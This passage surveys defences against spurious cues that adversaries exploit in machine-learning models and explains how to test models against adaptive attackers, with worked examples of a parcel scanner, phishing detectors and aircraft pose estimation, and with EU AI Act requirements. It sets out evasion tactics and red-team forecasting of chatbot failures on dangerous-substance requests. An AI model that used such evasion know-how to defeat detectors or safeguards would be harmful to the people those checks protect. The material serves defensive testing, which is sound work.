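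Linhardt and colleagues used 700 clean images per class and accepted a loss of up to 5 percent in accuracy on clean validation data. On handwritten digits, where a small mark had accompanied the digit 8 in training, the original network lost about 30 percent of its accuracy when every image carried the mark, while the pruned network lost almost none. On skin images with coloured patches, the refined version was the only method to raise accuracy on patched images by more than 10 percentage points, although it still relied on the patches to some extent. Retraining the whole network on clean images hardly helped with the skin images. On a task with mountain bikes and grey frames, where the original bias was small, no method improved accuracy on framed images.

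The test understates what an adversary could do, because it added the cue to images of every class, including the class associated with the cue. An adversary would add the cue only to images where it misleads the model. Pruning also does nothing about cues in the clean data. Every outdoor photograph has a background, so pruning is better suited to watermarks and stickers than to background cues such as lakes and bamboo.

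### Cues that nobody has named

No method can find every spurious cue from the training data alone. Alavi (2026) notes in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two causal explanations can fit the same data but differ on which feature is stable. A defender therefore needs other information, such as a teacher's judgement or data in which the cue fails.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang) looks for spurious cues in the errors a model makes on data it was not trained on. The method collects examples from different classes that the model gave the same label and looks for features they share in its internal representation. It then retrains the final layer so that these features no longer predict the label. Without group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays from 22.0 to 75.0 percent, but average accuracy fell from 90.8 to 79.0 percent. The gain may not come entirely from finding the right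 features, since the method still helped when the researchers substituted random ones. It helped little on the bird images when they used the original training data instead, which the model already classified almost perfectly. Because the method relies on errors, it would miss a cue that never fails in the defender's data.

Repairing some cues but not others can make an attack easier. In Alavi's simplified model, a feature that matches the label with probability $\rho$ has strength $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. The model adds the strengths of the features that point to the right answer, subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one, and is right if the total is positive. Suppose the core feature matches the label 85 percent of the time, for a strength of 1.7, and a background and a watermark each match it 90 percent of the time, for a strength of 2.2 each. The defender then randomises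 the background in the training data, which reduces its strength to zero.

| What the adversary changes | Total before the repair | Total after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 1.7 (right) | 3.9 (right) |
| Watermark only | 1.7 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Both | −2.7 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |

Before the repair, the adversary had to change both cues because either one could make up for the other, but afterwards changing the watermark is enough. Alavi proved that covering more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. Here, though, worst-group accuracy is zero both before and after the repair, so it doesn't show that the attack became easier. The defender can stop covering cues once the core feature is stronger than all the remaining cues combined.

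Automatic editing adds another risk, because a tool may change the bird along with the background. Let $p$ be the core feature's match rate and $\rho$ that of the only cue left uncovered. The share of accepted edits that damage the core feature must stay below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \rho}{2p - 1}$$

With match rates of 85 and 80 percent, the limit is about 7 percent. When Alavi's procedure chose from a library of exact edits, it beat methods that use group labels on the birds benchmark and one other. When it generated its own edits, it improved on standard training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

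| Defence | What the defender must have | How an adversary can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The cue's value for every training example | Use an unlabelled cue or an unusual example within a group |
| Randomisation | A known cue and a reliable way to edit it | Change a different cue |
| CFKD | A good image generator and a competent teacher | Use a cue the generator does not vary |
| Pruning | Clean data without the cue | Use a cue that the clean data contains |
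| ShortcutProbe | Varied data in which the cue sometimes fails | Use a cue that never fails in that data |

### When one kind of robustness weakens another

Many defences against adversaries use adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that this can increase the model's reliance on spurious cues.

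They began with a linear model in which the outcome $Y$ is a weighted sum of core features plus noise. The spurious features have no effect on $Y$ but correlate with the core ones. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the squared error after the most harmful change $\delta$ of limited size, which works out as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2\Big], \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1$$

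The attacker can add $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to every error, so training favours weights with a small norm. Suppose a core feature and a spurious one are almost always equal. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or one half on each, with almost the same predictions on unaltered inputs. The norm used depends on how the attacker's changes to the input are limited.

| Limit on the attacker | Norm with all weight on the core feature | Norm with the weight split equally |
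|---|---|---|
| Total change across features ($\ell_1$) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Straight-line length of the change ($\ell_2$) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest change to any one feature ($\ell_\infty$) | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two limits, using the spurious feature forces the attacker to spread a fixed budget over more features, so the model gains by relying on it. Under the third, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so splitting the weight brings no benefit. Relying on the spurious feature does help if it varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third has the same effect, and the norm falls to 0.33. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations with two core features and three spurious ones.

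They then tested 20 image networks that other researchers had trained against pixel changes. The networks covered two sizes, the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits, and five attack strengths. Five benchmarks gave broadly consistent results:

- **ObjectNet** contains photographs of household objects in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy here than their lower accuracy on ordinary photographs would explain. They showed no such extra loss on blurred or noisy images, which leave the background's link to the label intact.
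- **RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M** mark the important region of each image, so the team could add noise inside or outside it. Training under the $\ell_2$ limit made networks relatively less sensitive to the important region on both. Training under the $\ell_\infty$ limit did so only on RIVAL10.
- **ImageNet-9** is Xiao and colleagues' test with swapped backgrounds. The loss from a background of a random class was larger than for standard networks in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks.
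- **Waterbirds** is the bird task. The gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks.

The effect can be large. A ResNet-50 with the strongest $\ell_2$ training lost 18.9 percent of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when random-class backgrounds replaced same-class ones, while the standard network lost 9.7 percent. The $\ell_2$-trained network was also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 56.1 percent compared with 75.8 percent. A company that used this training to stop invisible tampering would lose accuracy on ordinary photographs and might also make the duck seller's work easier.

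A further experiment shows why the two goals conflict. Moayeri and colleagues tinted small photographs red or green according to their class. The stronger the link between tint and class, the better the network withstood tiny pixel changes, as long as the test images kept the link. The tint gave the network an extra signal that helped against an attacker limited to tiny changes, but an attacker who could recolour the whole photograph could use the tint to mislead the network.

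Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the conflict disappears. They varied how strongly the cue predicted the label and how easily a classifier could separate the classes by each feature. When the cue was both highly predictive and easier to use than the core feature, pixel changes under either the $\ell_\infty$ or the $\ell_2$ limit could increase reliance on it. But changes under the $\ell_\infty$ limit could reduce that reliance if the cue was only moderately predictive, or if the core feature was easier to use. Changes under the $\ell_2$ limit brought no consistent benefit.

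The conflict therefore arises only in some circumstances, but this finding gives a company little practical help. Wang and colleagues used linear classifiers and synthetic data with two features, and they note that ease of separation is hard to measure in real images. The bird data probably falls in the harmful range, because the background predicts the correct label 95 percent of the time and seems easy to learn.

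Small cues may behave differently from backgrounds. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) pasted a coloured rectangle into images of traffic signs so that it gave away the class. A vision transformer trained on these images scored 0.13 out of 1 on the original signs, using a measure that penalises both missed signs and false detections. After ordinary adversarial training it scored 0.93. One likely reason is that pixel changes can disrupt a small rectangle much more easily than a whole background.

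Dankworth and colleagues also trained networks on changes that made the networks break stated rules, such as "a sign that is not octagonal is not a stop sign". This raised the transformer's score slightly further, to 0.94, but someone has to write the rules and supply examples of each concept. The test also measured only what happens without the rectangle, whereas an adversary would paste in the wrong one.

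### Making cues harder to discover

Defences against discovery leave the model as it is and make its spurious cues more expensive to find. In the opening example, doubling the search cost to $600 cuts the seller's profit from $400 to $100. The effect disappears if two sellers split the cost. Secrecy and query limits don't help when the cue is a background that anyone could guess.

Secrecy also leaves honest users without an explanation when a model rejects them, and query limits inconvenience large sellers and developers more than someone who lists one bird a year. A company can instead watch for suspicious patterns, such as one account submitting photos of the same duck in front of 50 backgrounds. An adversary can avoid this by spreading the queries over many accounts or searching on a surrogate model.

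Frequent retraining is meant to make a cue useless before the adversary recovers the cost of finding it. If the background worked for only 40 listings instead of 100, the seller would lose $20. But most of the triggers that Tao's team found still worked at least half the time after retraining with different settings. If retraining only cut the seller's success rate from 40 to 30 percent, the profit would still be $200.

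Retraining is more useful when the new data includes correctly labelled examples of the attack, because the cue then predicts the label less well. Someone must first find those examples by other means, because the classifier did not flag the listings that fooled it.

### Making cues harder to change

A provenance check establishes where an input came from. Some cameras can sign a photograph cryptographically, so that a website can detect later edits. Requiring these signatures stops a seller from pasting bamboo behind a duck, but the seller can still photograph the duck in front of real bamboo. The requirement also shuts out honest sellers whose older cameras can't sign photos, unless the site makes exceptions, which adversaries can use too.

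The source of a cue matters more when the cue is a claim. The shopping agents that favoured a "best-selling" product relied on the seller's word. If the platform supplied the sales figures itself, a seller would have to make real sales or fake them, and both are harder than writing the claim.

An extra sensor helps if the change that fools the first sensor does not also fool the second, though a rule that catches more camouflaged trucks may also react to more decoys. For the trading site, a second photograph costs less than a sensor, but it adds little if the seller can use bamboo again. If the site instead requires every bird to stand in front of a plain grey sheet, the seller no longer controls the background. The classifier would need training on such photographs, and the seller could still choose the angle and the light.

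Raising the cost of staging from $1 to $5 per listing would eliminate the seller's profit in the opening example. But if honest sellers also had to spend the extra $4 on each of 10,000 listings, they would pay $40,000 in total. The best requirements are easy for honest people to meet but hard for anyone making a false claim. A real employee can get an employer to confirm a salary with almost no effort, while a fraudster needs an accomplice. When a company cannot impose such requirements, it can still give less weight to features that are easy to manipulate, as the redesigned scoring rule in Kenya did.

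### Taking away the profit

Human review works well against spurious cues, because the bamboo would not mislead a reviewer. But reviewers are slow and expensive, so companies often send them only the cases where the model has low confidence. An effective cue can make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence, as the pasted traffic light did with the bee, and those cases would never reach a reviewer.

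Random audits avoid this problem by selecting inputs regardless of the model's confidence. If the site checks 5 percent of listings at random, a seller with 100 misleading listings has a 0.6 percent chance of escaping every check, while a seller with ten has a 60 percent chance. In the opening example, each misleading listing earns $7 on average after staging costs. A penalty of more than $140 per detected listing would remove that gain, since 5 percent of $140 is $7.

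The adversary can respond by opening many accounts and abandoning any that the site catches. A penalty then works only if the site can collect it, for example from a deposit or from payments it has not yet released. Limiting how much a new account can gain also helps. The fraudster who took $30,000 in a day from a Kenyan lender would have got much less if new borrowers could take only small loans until they had repaid one.

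Audits also reveal errors that the model did not flag, which shows how often misleading listings get through and provides labelled examples for retraining. But they are weak against rare attacks that do great harm. If a single malicious program can shut down a hospital, checking one file in 20 after the fact is little protection. Reviewers also share some of the models' weaknesses, such as a preference for cheerful wording.

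### Why the tester must know the defence

Moayeri and colleagues describe the contest over tiny pixel changes as a game of cat and mouse in which the attacker generally has the advantage. One reason is that the attacker usually acts after the defence is in place and can adapt to it. A test that only repeats old attacks doesn't account for this adaptation.

Suppose 50 backgrounds fool the duck classifier, and the defender finds 20 of them and trains the model to handle those. The old attack now always fails, but the other 30 backgrounds may work as well as before. A tester who knows which 20 the defender used will start with different ones. KataGo's early defence and the hardened AI judge both withstood the old attacks, but a new search found weaknesses in each.

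A tester who knows the defence also knows which kind of change to try. A network trained to resist tiny pixel changes may pass every test that uses them while relying more on backgrounds than it did before. A tester who knows about the training and its side effects would replace the background.

Some adversaries will not know a company's defences, but others can learn a lot about them from former employees, leaked documents or the system's decisions. By testing the system against attackers who fully know the defences and again against attackers who don't, the company can see how much of its protection depends on secrecy and would be lost in a leak.

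## How to test a model against changes an adversary would choose

A tester who knows the defence knows which changes to try first, but the company also needs to know how much money or effort an adversary would need to make each change, and how much damage the change would do. Testers can't learn this from a held-out dataset, which developers keep out of training, or from one that has shifted naturally.

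A test against an adversary needs four more parts:

1. The tester lists the cues that the model might rely on, using common sense, statistics of the training data, interpretability tools and past attacks.
2. For each cue, the tester estimates who can change it and what that would cost them in money, time and risk.
3. For each input, the tester searches the permitted settings of these cues for the one that does most harm.
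4. The tester reports the error rate at a range of budgets.

Let $A_B(x)$ be the set of inputs that an adversary can submit in place of $x$ for a cost of at most $B$. The test estimates the worst-case risk at each budget:

$$R(B) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in A_B(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

If every change uses some of the adversary's budget, $R(0)$ is the ordinary error rate. The curve never falls as the budget grows, because every change allowed under a smaller budget is still allowed under a larger one.

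*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that tests with tiny pixel changes should report a curve of error rate against the size of the change. Most researchers instead fix one size in advance. Testing at only one size or budget can rank two models wrongly. Suppose one spam filter misses 3 percent of spam until the sender spends $10 and 80 percent after that, while another misses 10 percent at every budget up to $500. A tester who tries only free changes will choose the first filter.

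### A parcel scanner

In this invented example, a depot uses an AI scanner to find contraband. The scanner misses 4 percent of contraband in ordinary parcels, but 80 percent when a certain packing material is present, which is true of 0.5 percent of parcels. The average miss rate is

$$0.995 \cdot 0.04 + 0.005 \cdot 0.80 = 0.0438$$

or 4.4 percent. A smuggler who adds the material gets 80 percent. A random test on 1,000 parcels of contraband would include about five with the material, and the scanner would miss about four of those. Nobody would notice them among the 40 other misses without sorting the results by packing material.

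The expected loss depends on what smugglers know and what the trick costs them. Let $q$ be the share of smugglers who know about the material, $c$ its price, and $v$ what a smuggler earns from a parcel that gets through. Staff open a share $d$ of all parcels that contain the material and find any contraband inside. If $m$ is the miss rate for smugglers who pack as usual, an informed smuggler gains by adding the material when

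$$v\,\big[0.8(1-d) - m\big] > c$$

In that case, the overall miss rate is

$$(1-q)\,m + q \cdot 0.8(1-d)$$

Suppose that smugglers send 10,000 parcels a year, and that each one that gets through earns the smuggler $500 and does $1,000 of harm.

| Informed smugglers | Price of the material | Share that staff open | Do informed smugglers use it? | Contraband missed | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
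| None | $10 | None | – | 4.4% | $0.44 million |
| 10% | $10 | None | Yes | 11.9% | $1.19 million |
| 50% | $10 | None | Yes | 42.2% | $4.22 million |
| 50% | $200 | None | Yes | 42.2% | $4.22 million |
| 50% | $10 | Half | Yes | 22.1% | $2.21 million |
| 50% | $200 | Half | No | 4.2% | $0.42 million |

Raising the material's price to $200 achieves nothing by itself, because the material still adds about $378 to a smuggler's expected earnings. Opening half of the parcels roughly halves the loss. Doing both stops the attack, because the expected gain falls to $179, less than the price.

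The searches also cost something. If the depot handles ten million parcels a year, 50,000 of them contain the material, and staff would open 25,000 of these, nearly all innocent. This saves $3.8 million compared with the fourth row of the table, so the searches are worthwhile if each costs less than about $152, including the delay to honest senders.

The example keeps the number of contraband parcels fixed, which probably understates the danger. Few people would post contraband with a 4 percent chance of success, but many more might at 80 percent.

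The share of informed smugglers is the hardest number to estimate, and it will grow as word spreads. For chatbots, *SCARCE* (2026) frames the problem as estimating the probability of a policy violation per turn when a given fraction of users are adversarial. It notes that neither success rates for a fixed set of attacks nor forecasts based on the volume of use give this probability. A tester who cannot estimate the share can still report the loss for several values of it, as the table does.

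### A test with prices on phishing detectors

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on detectors of phishing websites, which impersonate real sites to steal passwords. The dataset describes 11,055 websites by 30 features, each rated as suspicious, neutral or legitimate.

One test of phishing detectors scored each improvement in a site's feature ratings by the effort it takes. Raising a surface feature, such as the site's links, by one level counts as 1 unit, for a change that takes up to a day. Raising a feature that takes weeks to build up, such as the domain's age or traffic, counts as 4 units per level. For each phishing site that a detector caught, a program tried combinations of changes in order of effort until the detector accepted the site. This search finds the successful combination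 that takes the least effort, up to a limit of 18 units.

The four detectors correctly classified 92.7 to 96.5 percent of websites in the ordinary test. For each of them, the median budget an attacker needed to get a detected phishing site accepted was 2 units, so the most accurate detector was no better than the least accurate on this measure. In the team's results by budget, 22 to 28 percent of detected sites stayed detected against an attacker with 2 units, and 2 to 3 percent against an attacker with 4.

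The search also showed that each detector's weakness lay mostly in three features, which accounted for 82 to 96 percent of the changes. The features changed most often included the site's links and its security certificate, which anyone can get for free.

Allagan and colleagues then tried detectors that used only eight features, most of them expensive to change. The certificate was still one of the eight, and the median cost was still 2 units. The restriction helped only when they also assumed that attackers could not make the expensive features look fully legitimate. Under that assumption, three of the four detectors caught 17 to 19 percent of the sites whatever the attacker did within the 18-unit limit. Their ordinary accuracy was about 90 percent, compared with 95 percent or more with all features.

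Allagan and colleagues assumed the costs instead of measuring them. When they doubled the cost of surface changes, the median cost of evading the detector they checked doubled to 4 units, but the three most common target features stayed the same. The ranking of weaknesses is therefore more reliable than the cost estimates. The dataset is also old and leaves out signals that modern detectors use, and the team edited entries in a table rather than real websites. Their attacker could only remove suspicious signs, and one who could also add reassuring content would face the same or lower costs.

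### Searching for the worst camera angle

The phishing team could search thoroughly because each feature has only three values. Many cues, such as camera tilt, vary continuously, so the result for them depends on the search method.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, August 2026) compared three methods on a system that works out an aircraft's position from a camera image during landing. Such a system can serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails or someone jams it. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position. A small error in locating the corners can produce a large error in the position.

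Theau and Ducoffe rotated 100 images, as if the aircraft were banking, and in some tests also changed the contrast. They counted a position error above 1,000 metres as a failure.

- **Random search** tries settings at random and keeps the worst.
- **Gradient search** uses the step-by-step method that failed on tilted photographs in Engstrom's experiment.
- **Global search** divides the range of settings into intervals and tests the middle of each. It then subdivides those that could still contain the worst setting, either because the error in the middle is large or because the interval is wide enough to hide a larger one.

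Global search caused the most failures at every limit on rotation, from 2 to 30 degrees. Gradient search did no better than random search on rotation alone and did worse when the contrast could also change. It again got stuck on small peaks in the error.

Whether a system passes could depend on the search method. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate changes in contrast, the median error found by gradient search levelled off at around 500 metres, well below the threshold. The median error found by global search exceeded 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per image.

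The global search also showed that the system was most vulnerable near the runway. Within about 2,600 metres, allowing rotations of around 15 degrees was enough to make it fail on 90 percent of images. From further away, reaching that failure rate meant allowing about 30 degrees.

In theory, global search eventually finds the worst setting, but only if the network keeps choosing the same candidate runway, the runway's corners move smoothly as the image rotates, and they do not form a shape that the geometric calculation cannot handle. After ten rounds, the search had narrowed the likely location of the worst rotation to less than 20 percent of the range. This does not prove that the rest is safe, because a method of this type can return to intervals it has passed over.

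These results measure a safety margin and do not predict an attack, because nobody chooses an aircraft's bank angle to fool its camera. They still matter for ordinary flights, since an aircraft in turbulence passes through many angles and may reach one at which the network fails. The failure count also includes images in which the network found no usable runway. Theau and Ducoffe scored these as errors of 5,000 metres, although reporting no position may be less dangerous than reporting a wrong one.

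### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A search can find a failure without showing how often it would occur in normal use. Extreme-value methods estimate that frequency by extrapolating from the worst results in a small sample to the worst results in a much larger one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* applies the idea to chatbots. For each request $x$, the researchers measured the probability $p(x)$ that the model responds with some unwanted behaviour. A request with a probability of one in 100,000 will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once, but the probability itself still carries information. They converted each probability to a score:

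$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the share of requests with a score above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, follows a simple pattern among the highest scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in their sample. The worst of $n$ requests should have a score that about one request in $n$ exceeds, so setting $S(\psi) = 1/n$ gives the forecast

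$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose the slope $a$ is −2 and the line predicts a failure probability of 0.001 percent for the worst of 1,000 requests. With 100 times as many requests, the worst request's score rises by $\log(100)/2$, or 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 32 percent. A test of 1,000 requests would probably show no failures, but the model would be likely to fail within a few tries on the worst of 100,000.

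The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

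The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, which is true for some adversaries. If someone draws 90,000 requests from the same source as the tester and keeps the most effective, the forecast applies to their best result. The researchers did not test adversaries who adapt their requests to the model.

The parcel scanner shows how such a forecast can fail. A random sample of 100 parcels has a 61 percent chance of containing none with the packing material. In that case, the ten highest miss probabilities all come from ordinary parcels, and a line fitted to them will not predict the jump to 80 percent for parcels with the material. Even a good forecast for next year's ordinary parcels would not cover smugglers who deliberately use the material.

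Another approach makes failures more common during testing and then corrects for it. The tester samples from an altered distribution $Q$, in which failures are frequent, and weights each one by how much likelier it is under the real distribution $P$:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) develops a version for AI agents. According to the paper, the estimate can collapse if the altered distribution rarely visits a route to failure that matters under the real distribution, $P$. Adversaries add another problem because $P$ itself changes once people learn which inputs work.

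### What a search misses and what it exaggerates

A search tests only some of the permitted changes, so the highest error it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case risk. If it finds nothing, the model may be robust or the search may be weak. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that inconsistencies between attack implementations can severely distort results and create a false sense of security. Using several methods and keeping the worst result for each input raises the lower bound. A tester can also train a copy of the model with a planted cue and check whether the search finds it.

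The lower bound holds only if the tester measures the error on fresh inputs. Suppose that 100 packing materials have no effect on the scanner, and the tester tries each on 50 parcels of contraband. If the true miss rate is 4 percent with every material, there is about a 77 percent chance that the scanner misses at least 12 percent of the parcels for one or more materials. Retesting any such material on new parcels would show that the result was a coincidence.

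A search can only find cues that it is able to change. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial check by estimating the probability that the next sampled session will contain a failure unlike any seen so far. If that probability is high, the list of failures is incomplete. If it is low, new kinds of failure should be rare in similar sessions. The method can also account for a known change in the mix of sessions, which the researchers tested by sampling short sessions twice as often as long ones. But testers don't know in advance what an adversary will do, so a low probability is much less reassuring when someone is looking for a new kind of failure.

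A test can also overstate the danger if it gives the adversary unrealistic powers. If the packing material costs more than the contraband is worth, no smuggler would use it, even though the 80 percent miss rate is real. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that optimising for failures can find some too rare ever to occur in use. The tester should therefore record what each failure required, including the number of queries and any access to the model's internals. Allagan and colleagues checked the effect of limiting queries. With a simple search of only 50 queries, the share of phishing sites still detected at a budget of 2 units was at most 8 percentage points higher than under the exact search, so the limit would have given little protection.

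### What official guidance and EU law ask for

In the NIST taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, since it has to work against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. They recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together to show whether improving one has reduced the other. In their view, adversarial testing can make an attack harder than many attackers are willing or able to attempt, but it cannot guarantee safety. Organisations that use AI for high-stakes decisions may therefore need other protections. The taxonomy does not recommend how much risk to accept.

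Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be legally binding for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page shows separate requirements for accidents and attacks. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err.

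A test on naturally shifted data alone would be weak evidence that a system meets paragraph 5. But the article specifies no test method, budget or maximum error rate. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but does not specify that these include accuracy under attack. It is also unclear how far paragraph 5 covers gaming. A loan applicant who tidies up a bank account is entitled to apply and may be breaking no rule, so the word "unauthorised" does not fit them well.

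These requirements do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two starting dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

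Technical standards may eventually supply the missing detail, and a system that follows the official ones will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Delays in writing these standards were one reason for postponing the deadlines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the others were still in development.
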